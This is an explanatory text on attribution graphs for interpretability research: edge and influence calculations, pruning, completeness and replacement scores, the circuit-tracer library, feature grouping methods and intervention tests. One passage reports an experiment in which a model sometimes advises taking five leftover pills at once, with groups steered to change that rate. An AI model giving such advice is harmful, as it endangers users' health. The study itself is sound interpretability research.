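Suppose a vision transformer has a feature for harbour scenes that is active on one patch of a photograph, and a water feature that is active on another patch with an activation of 3 (all numbers here are made up). A single attention head connects the two patches, with an attention weight of 0.5, and copies vectors without changing them. If we ignore normalisation, the Jacobian multiplies by 0.5. If the dot product of the water feature's decoder vector and the harbour feature's encoder vector is 0.8, the virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

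Three other nodes also have edges to the harbour feature:

| Source | Edge weight | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| Water feature | 1.2 | 0.43 |
| Hull feature | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Car park feature | −0.4 | 0.14 |
| Error node | 0.3 | 0.11 |

The edges add up to a preactivation of 2.0. The last column shows each edge's absolute value divided by 2.8, the sum of all the absolute values.

Edges split up the preactivation exactly, but they don't always predict the effect of removing a source. Suppose the harbour feature has a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1. Without the hull feature, its preactivation falls from 2.0 to 1.1, and its activation falls by 0.9, the value of the edge. Without the water feature, the preactivation falls to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the harbour feature switches off and its activation falls by 2.0 instead of 1.2.

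A graph from Ameisen and colleagues shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, then through features for saying "DAG", to the output. Direct edges also connect the word features to the output, representing information that attention carries to the last token without further processing by an MLP. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show.

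### Why each input needs its own graph

The edge formula separates a part that changes with the input from the virtual weight, which may not change. Dunefsky and colleagues had already factorised their transcoder circuits in this way. If two features are connected only through the residual stream at one position, the virtual weight is the same for every input, so it might be possible to draw a single graph for the whole model.

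The obstacle is interference. All features write to the same residual stream, so almost any two have a nonzero virtual weight, even if they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They also sampled virtual weights among 1,000 features and checked them against about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active on the same token.

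One remedy is to scale the virtual weight $V_{st}$ by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

For the game feature, this brought many more sensible connections to the top of the list. But it also ranked some connections with tiny virtual weights highly, merely because their features are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. A graph for a single input largely avoids the problem of unused connections by including only features that are active on that input. But such graphs are "execution traces" rather than general algorithms, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put it in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint report by five organisations from August 2025. For example, a graph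 can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

### Indirect influence

An edge covers only one step, but many features affect the output through several other features. To measure a node's total influence, Ameisen and colleagues first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the sum of these values for the target, as in the last column of the example. From here on, $A$ is the matrix of these shares, with one row per target and one column per source. Each row adds to 1, except the rows of embedding and error nodes, which have no inputs.

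Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path. The entries of $A^2$ are the total strengths of all two-step paths, those of $A^3$ cover three-step paths, and so on. The influence of every node on every other is therefore

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards through the network, so there are no loops, and the powers of $A$ become zero once they exceed the length of the longest path. The formula on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If there are several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

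In the invented example, suppose the logit for the label "harbour" has an edge of 3 from the harbour feature and an edge of 1 from the hull feature, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Water affects the logit only through the harbour feature, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.43, or about 0.32. Hull affects the logit both directly and through the harbour feature, so its influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.32, or about 0.49. Hull therefore influences the label more than water does, although water is the stronger input to the harbour feature.

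Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers a score. The car park feature has an influence of 0.11 on the label, even though it lowers the score. Two inputs of 5 and −4.9 almost cancel out, but both would receive large shares. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this would remove inhibition from the measure. Influence is therefore useful for deciding which nodes to look at, but working out what a node does requires the signed edges.

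### Pruning

Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges. Pruning removes the parts with the least influence on the output, in two steps. The first step ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80 percent of the total influence. The second scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98 percent of the total score. These settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by about 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

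They compared several node thresholds on one prompt, again about an acronym. The last column shows completeness, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default pruning leaves 55 nodes, few enough to read one by one. Raising completeness by 17 percentage points would take more than four times as many. A concept missing from the pruned graph may still have been active and contributed a little, so its absence is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

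A transcoder with fewer active features would also give a smaller graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning in GPT-2, a small language model, and found that combining the two works best. They recommend training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to the desired size.

### Completeness and replacement scores

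The local replacement model always reproduces the output, so a matching output doesn't show how much its features contribute and how much the error nodes do. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores to measure this, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that runs from the embeddings to the output through features alone.

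The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to embeddings. The tracing starts with one unit of influence at the output and moves backwards, dividing the influence at each node among its inputs according to their shares. All of it ends at embeddings or error nodes, because only these have no inputs.

In the invented example, suppose half of the water feature's input comes from an error node and the other half from the picture. The hull and car park features get all their input from the picture. The harbour feature's error node then accounts for 0.75 × 0.11 = 0.08 of the influence on the label, and the water feature's for 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16. Together they account for 0.24, so the replacement score is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The completeness score uses weights of 1 for the label itself, 0.75 for harbour, 0.49 for hull, 0.32 for water and 0.11 for car park, which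 add up to 2.67. Error nodes account for 0.24 of that total, so completeness is 1 − 0.24/2.67, or about 0.91. Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it also counts the well-explained steps of a path that eventually leads back to an error.

The difference between the scores shows up when Ameisen and colleagues compare the two kinds of transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they report:

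| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Both sets had 10 million features, and both graphs use the default pruning. Completeness is almost the same, so the average step is about equally well explained. But paths through per-layer transcoders tend to have more steps, and errors can enter at each one. If errors supplied 20 percent of the input at every step, 64 percent of the influence would be free of errors after two steps, but only 41 percent after four. For another prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Each of these comparisons uses a single prompt, but CLTs also scored better on average across the unpruned graphs of 260 prompts, and switching to them improved the scores more than any other change of method.

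Shorter paths aren't always more accurate. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces it with features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. However, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforce each other across layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph is less faithful in this respect, despite its higher score.

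Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement score to compare many transcoder designs in GPT-2. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders, even with about the same number of parameters, though the margin wasn't dramatic. Transcoders with a skip path reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately than those without one, but this didn't raise the replacement score on GPT-2. This may be because the skip path also carries forward errors from earlier layers, which help with reconstruction but lower the replacement score. They also trained a set of skip transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Progress on accurate activations, accurate outputs or low graph error therefore doesn't guarantee progress on the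 other two.

The scores also depend on how much of the graph they cover. In a pruned graph, removed nodes count as errors. Lindsey and colleagues add each removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, uses the same two names for scores of a subgraph that a user has selected and grouped. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that only the grouped features count as explained in these scores. A score of 0.6 for such a subgraph is therefore not comparable to 0.6 for a complete graph.

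### Earlier circuits from gradients

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) linked SAE features into causal graphs before attribution graphs existed, and used them, among other things, to make a classifier ignore irrelevant cues. The paper weights each feature by its total effect, which is how much the model's performance would change if the feature were set to zero. Measuring this directly means switching off each feature in turn and rerunning the model, which is slow with thousands of active features. The paper instead estimates the effects from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate.

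The earlier neuron, which computes ReLU(water + hull − 1), also shows why a gradient can give a wrong estimate of an input's effect. With water at 1 and hull at 0.5, the neuron's output is 0.5. The gradient with respect to water is 1, which suggests that removing water would lower the output by 1. The actual drop is only 0.5, because the output can't go below zero. An SAE feature often acts on the next one through thousands of such neurons, and the errors can add up.

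With transcoders, there is no nonlinearity between the source and target features, so the gradient gives the direct effect exactly. The only remaining nonlinearity is at the target, like the harbour feature's threshold of 1. Hanna and colleagues therefore describe the edges of transcoder circuits as more accurate. But the edges are exact only for the local replacement model, which has frozen attention patterns and its own features. Marks and colleagues approximate effects in the original network, so the choice depends partly on whether exact effects matter more than studying that network directly.

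Earlier software also required a dataset of examples and a measure of performance, which suits the study of a general behaviour such as making verbs agree with their subjects. An attribution graph needs only one prompt. This makes it easier to explore a model without a hypothesis, but combining the graphs of many prompts to explain a whole task is still an open problem.

### The circuit-tracer library

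Circuit-tracer, the library that Hanna and colleagues describe, handles every step after the transcoders are trained. It computes the graph for a prompt, prunes it, and displays it in a browser, where users can label and group nodes. Users can then change features to test the result. They can also trace the difference between two logits, for example to see why a model preferred "boat" to "ship". To save memory, the library loads the large decoder matrices from disk only when they are needed. This lets Gemma-2-2B fit on a graphics processor with 15 GB of memory, which Google offers free through Colab. People who don't write code can draw graphs on Neuronpedia.

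At first, the library worked only with per-layer transcoders. Version 0.2.0 added CLTs in August 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*), and Neuronpedia gained tools for intervening on features at the same time. Since version 0.3.1, the library can work with any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers format if the user writes a short mapping that identifies the model's parts (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). This more general mode is slower and needs more memory.

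In practice, the limit is the supply of transcoders, since a graph needs one for every MLP in the model. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* package, version 0.5.0, which a third party publishes from its own copy of the code, lists ready-made sets for the following models:

| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
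| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |

CLTs are available for only three of these models, so most users have to use per-layer transcoders, which give longer paths. The package also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default, so graphs for longer prompts can leave out active features.

In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced support for TopK per-layer transcoders. They also added a different kind of graph to Neuronpedia. This graph, developed by a group called OpenMOSS, has nodes for attention as well as for MLP features, and shows which pairs of features cause one position to attend to another. So far, Neuronpedia offers it only for Qwen3-1.7B.

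## Grouping features into named concepts

Even after pruning, an attribution graph is seldom small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the acronym graph, with 55 nodes, is one of the easier ones. The features also have no names, so a researcher has to work out what each one responds to before interpreting its edges. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours for one prompt.

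To make a graph readable, researchers label its important features and merge those that play the same role into a supernode, which they treat as one concept. Both steps involve judgement, so the names in a published circuit depend on the researchers' choices.

### What a label rests on

To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues look at the texts on which it is most active and at some on which its activity is moderate or weak. They also check which output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses and which features it is connected to in the graph.

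Many features in early layers respond to one particular word, so their inputs are enough to label them. Many features in late layers promote one particular token, so their outputs are enough. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and may need all three kinds of evidence. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

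A label based on a single prompt can easily be wrong. Birardi and Paulo give the example of a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". From this prompt alone, it could be a feature for the word "is". But on other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and it was by far most active on a "the" directly before "capital". They therefore labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

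### Merging features in the acronym circuit

When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter here, because the model only needs the initial D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into one supernode, "Digital". They also merge six features that promote D as the first letter into "say D_". With these groups, the graph's three main paths are:

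- "Digital" → "say D_" → "say DAG" → output
- "Analytics" → "say _A" → "say DA_" → "say DAG" → output
- "Group" → features for saying G in third place → "say DAG" → output

Another group of features responds to being inside an acronym, and a further group responds to the N already in the prompt. Together, these groups help the model write an acronym and continue it without repeating the N.

To check the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal activation. Doing this to a word's supernode suppressed the features for its initial, and changing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also affected "say DA_". The same change to "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, partly because this supernode contains a single feature. Multiplying that feature's activation by −5 did have an effect. A weak effect can therefore reflect how few features a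 researcher put in the group as well as how little the concept matters.

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They have no fixed rule, and use whichever of these similarities matters for the claim they want to make. They also prefer groups whose members promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction, because the members' effects could otherwise cancel out and make the group appear to do nothing.

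Merging nodes also means merging edges. The edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is a weighted average over the features in $T$:

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

$A_{ts}$ is again the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $x_t$ is the share that comes from outside $T$. Suppose "say D_" had only two features. The first gets all its input from outside the group, including 60 percent from "Digital". The second gets half its input from the first feature and 20 percent from "Digital". The edge from "Digital" is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47. A simple average would give 0.4, because it would count both features equally even though half the second feature's input comes from within the group.

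The right grouping depends on the question. To study how the model distinguishes "Digital" in a company's name from "digital" in ordinary text, a researcher would have to keep the three features apart. In a more extreme case, the "Michael Jordan" supernode for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" includes features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and a polysemantic feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The last feature belongs in the group because it helps to represent Jordan on this prompt, but the label would not fit when the same feature is active in a business report.

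This may be why grouping is hard to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. They can't leave every feature ungrouped, because they need groups to compensate for feature splitting.

### Probe prompting

Birardi proposed an automatic method called probe prompting in November 2025, and the 2026 paper with Paulo tests a revised version on Gemma-2-2B. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software records where each feature in the graph is active on these prompts, then uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles:

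| Role | Typical activity across the prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | peaks on the same content word | "iPhone" |
| Concept | peaks on several related content words | "Hopper", active on the painter's name and on *Nighthawks* |
| Relationship | spread over much of the prompt | "(capital) related" |
| Say X | peaks on words like "is" and "the", from layer 7 onwards | "say founder" |

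A feature's name comes from the content word on which it is most active or, for "say X" features, from a content word nearby. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting subgraph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A person had grouped 21 features from the same graph into five supernodes, which scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. But both scores tend to rise as more features are grouped, regardless of how the groups are named.

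Birardi and Paulo therefore also tested the groups by intervening on them. To change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed groups from the first state's graph and amplified the corresponding groups from the second. They compared this with two controls. One used the same number of random features from the same layers, and the other used the most influential features in the graph, with the same total influence as the named groups. The table shows how often the new answer appeared in the model's output.

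| Task | Pairs | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For companies, another table in the paper gives 50.0 percent for the named groups. For painters, the last column covers only 56 pairs, and its difference from the named groups is not statistically significant.

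The named groups also had more chances to succeed than the controls. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups, adjusted the strength of the intervention, and counted the best result. For the controls, they adjusted only the strength. When they used all the groups at a fixed strength, the success rate was 31.4 percent for states and 6.7 percent for books.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the names matter. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to Austin. They succeeded for 40 states with their own groups and for 38 with the human-made groups. When they shuffled the names among the features in the human-made groups, every attempt failed, so the names help select the right features. But the paper doesn't compare probe prompting with another automatic way of grouping, so it doesn't show that these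 rules are better than the alternatives.

Some of the names are still doubtful. Amplifying the "company" group was meant to change the answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus, but the model produced "Rift", the product, instead. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the group represents the product rather than the company.

The same feature can also have different names in different graphs. When a feature appeared in the graphs of two states, it was in the same supernode 77 percent of the time. In another 16 percent of cases it moved to a corresponding one, for example from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". A feature that can have either name is probably not specific to either city, and may promote capitals more generally. The remaining 7 percent moved to unrelated supernodes. For books, 40 percent moved to unrelated supernodes, although problems with matching literary names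 may have inflated this figure.

### Clustering by attribution profile

In *ADAG* (April 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automate the process without defining roles in advance. They apply it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, but their method would also work with transcoder features.

The text around a unit's strongest activation can leave out what caused it. After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain a neuron's activity. ADAG's first change is therefore to give each unit an attribution profile. The profile estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the unit's activation, and how much the unit contributed to each of the most likely next tokens.

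To compare two units, ADAG computes the cosine similarity $a$ of their input profiles and the cosine similarity $c$ of their output profiles. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

$$\frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

If two units respond to the same words ($a = 0.9$) but have very different effects ($c = 0.1$), their score is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, the score is zero. ADAG averages this score over all prompts on which both units appear in the graph, then divides the units into groups with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

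Arora and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on prompts about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of units within a group had opposite effects on every output, against 10.3 percent for k-means, a common clustering algorithm. The groups were also much more even in size, and their silhouette score was 0.19, against 0.02 for k-means. This score is close to 1 when units are much more similar to their own group than to any other, and close to 0 when they lie near a boundary. One variant reached 0.27, but its groups were less even and 5.2 percent of pairs had opposite effects. Even the better methods therefore produced groups without sharp boundaries.

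One language model then writes a description of each group, and another uses it to predict the group's profile. On eight groups that people had made, an expert's descriptions of the inputs gave an average correlation of 0.78 between prediction and measurement, and the language model's gave 0.77. For the outputs, the language model's descriptions did better, with 0.81 against the expert's 0.65. The language model had an advantage, though, because Arora and colleagues used the best of its 20 descriptions for each group, chosen by the same score.

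The labels often matched the effects of interventions. On the Dallas prompt, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. The labels matched less well in a second experiment, which used a prompt that sometimes leads the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Arora and colleagues switched groups off or doubled their activations, and measured how often the model gave harmful advice. Without intervention, it did so 28 percent of the time.

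| Label of the group | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the "pills safety redirect" group made the model give more harmful advice, as the name suggests. But two other groups had the opposite effect to what their labels suggest. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. This may be because the labels describe effects on the next token, while the experiment measured the whole answer.

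### A label that fits the examples but is wrong

Addition is a rare case in which researchers can check labels almost completely, because they can run the model on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from dataset examples alone. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had labelled it as meaning that the sum ends in 5, because of what followed it in the examples. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but the feature would be active on 37 + 58 only if the wrong label were correct.

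They also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to a few inputs or merely seemed to because those inputs were common in the dataset. They expect such problems to be worse for less clear-cut concepts, such as degrees of refusal, which have no complete set of test cases.

Grouping adds another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

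When researchers say that a model detected "water" in a photograph, they are partly interpreting what they measured. They can measure which features were active and how those features contributed to the label "harbour" in the local replacement model, but they have to judge whether the features belong together and whether "water" is the right name for the group. The group might instead respond to any large blue surface, which researchers could check with photographs of a blue tarpaulin and of a river at night.

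Intervening on the original photograph would not show which label is right, because suppressing the group could lower the score for "harbour" under either one. Similarly, suppressing the "6 + 9" feature could disrupt the answer to 36 + 59 even if the feature were mislabelled "the sum ends in 5".

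## Testing whether a traced concept does the work

An attribution graph with accurate labels can still misdescribe how the model works, because it describes the local replacement model, which matches the original's activations on one input but may compute them by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different function from the original, and would then make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that training on varied data and requiring the CLT to reproduce every layer's MLP output make this less likely, but they can't guarantee it.

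Matching outputs don't show that a replacement model works the same way as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7 percent of tokens, and concludes that poor features can't explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing at that size. But the match was measured on a narrow set of prompts, and the two models could have reached the same answers in different ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore treats a graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding only when researchers carry out an intervention. The features in such a test still come from the transcoder, but the researchers measure the effect on the original model's output.

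### Ablation, negative steering and patching

To change a feature in the original model, researchers multiply its activation by a factor $M$ and adjust the MLP's output to match. A feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d$ contributes $a\,d$, so the adjustment is

$$\Delta y = (M - 1)\,a\,d$$

Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution (ablation), while setting $M = -1$ subtracts it twice (negative steering).

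Ameisen and colleagues often need negative values of $M$ because ablation changes the output too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, if half of a model's information about water is in the error nodes, ablating the water features leaves that half in place. Negative steering compensates for this, but it can put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces, which makes a large effect harder to interpret.

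CLT features raise a further problem because they write to several layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the original model's output at layer 3 partly depends on its output at layer 2. Subtracting the feature at layer 2 already weakens layer 3, so subtracting it again at layer 3 would count the effect twice.

Constrained patching avoids this. Researchers choose a range of layers, calculate the adjusted MLP outputs for the whole range from the undisturbed run, and hold them fixed. The model then computes freely from the last layer of the range onwards, except for the attention patterns, which stay as they were. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range after each change. This includes knock-on effects within the range, but errors build up because the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

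With constrained patching, the result depends on the layer where the patched range ends. In the acronym circuit, the "Analytics" features mostly act through groups in layer 13 and later. If the range extends past those groups, their outputs are held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several end layers and report the one with the largest effect.

Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to hold, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed product of decoder and encoder vectors in both the original model and the replacement. If a graph contains the chain water → harbour scene → "say harbour" → output, suppressing the water feature is bound to lower the score of the harbour-scene feature. Checking whether "say harbour" and the output also change is a better test, because those effects depend on how the original model's MLPs react.

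### Two paths to "basketball"

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65 percent confidence. Its attribution graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads to features for saying the name of a sport, which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the "Michael Jordan" supernode and leads to features for discussions of basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". Both supernodes also have direct edges to the output.

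If the paths run in parallel, suppressing either one should weaken the answer but leave the other path mostly intact. If the name activated the "sport" features, suppressing "Michael Jordan" would weaken those features too. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either supernode had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball, halfway along the second path, also had a large effect.

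Suppressing the "Michael Jordan" features could have weakened the "sport" features but had little effect on them. This is better evidence for separate paths than the reverse test, because this model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The name comes before "sport", so suppressing features on "sport" could hardly have affected the features on the name.

### How well graphs predict the effects

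Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measuring how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence on the output, calculated over all paths, predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

They then took pairs of features, ablated the source using constrained patching over its own layer and the next two, and measured the change in the target's activation relative to its original value. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72 (identical rankings would give 1), so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which pairs interact most strongly. But both quantities are absolute values, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs predict the direction of an effect. Some of the agreement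 probably also comes from direct edges, which are almost certain to pass.

A third experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both at one token, then subtracted each model's undisturbed activations to isolate its response. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ of their squared length, which matches the measured error. The responses at that layer therefore seem to be about equally strong but to point in directions some 37 degrees apart.

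The discrepancies compound over later layers. The directions of the changes diverge gradually, but their sizes can end up completely different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the local replacement model holds the normalisation denominators constant, so normalisation doesn't limit a change as it grows. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct activations more accurately. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a lower error after one layer, but in the largest versions the error grew slightly faster after that.

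These results are hard to reconcile with the many successful interventions on individual circuits, but those interventions test less. Ameisen and colleagues call them very coarse because they typically change a whole supernode and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. In principle, a graph predicts the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature. These predictions were reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse after many layers.

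*DifFRACT* (2026) draws attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. For 86 target features, the paper compares each source feature's influence in the graph with the effect of ablating that feature in the original model. It describes the agreement as comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found, although the two tests aren't identical and the targets come from the paper's own case studies.

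*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a less favourable result from comparing the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs. An MLP's Jacobian describes how a small change in each input number affects each output number. If a transcoder works the same way as the MLP, their Jacobians should be similar. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two, treated as long vectors, was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from features that closely match a single neuron, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. Many features therefore seem to help predict the MLP's output without reflecting how it responds to small changes. However, some mismatch is unavoidable with so few active features, and the paper didn't test larger changes, such as ablations.

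High graph scores don't rule out this kind of mismatch. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training CLTs, reports completeness scores of 0.95, but completeness only measures how little of the graph consists of errors. Training transcoders to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs addresses the mismatch more directly. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls this Jacobian matching.

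### A circuit with a missing step

In a language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to show that a graph is wrong. One group of researchers therefore built a small network by hand. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

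$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

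The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. About two first-layer features were active on a typical input, and these wrote to both layers. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but their second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network's does.

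The CLT can skip the second step because the answer is true for only four of the 16 inputs, and a single first-layer feature can recognise each of them. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. This feature and three more like it add up to $i$ without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$. The trained CLT contained a similar lookup table with eight features. Four corresponded to the true cases, and the other four detected that a pair did not differ and cancelled the values that would otherwise be wrong.

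A graph drawn from this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer directly, with no step from the two XORs to the AND. An intervention on the original network reveals the mistake, because cutting the connection between its first and second layers destroys the answer. If the CLT's circuit were correct, the cut would make no difference.

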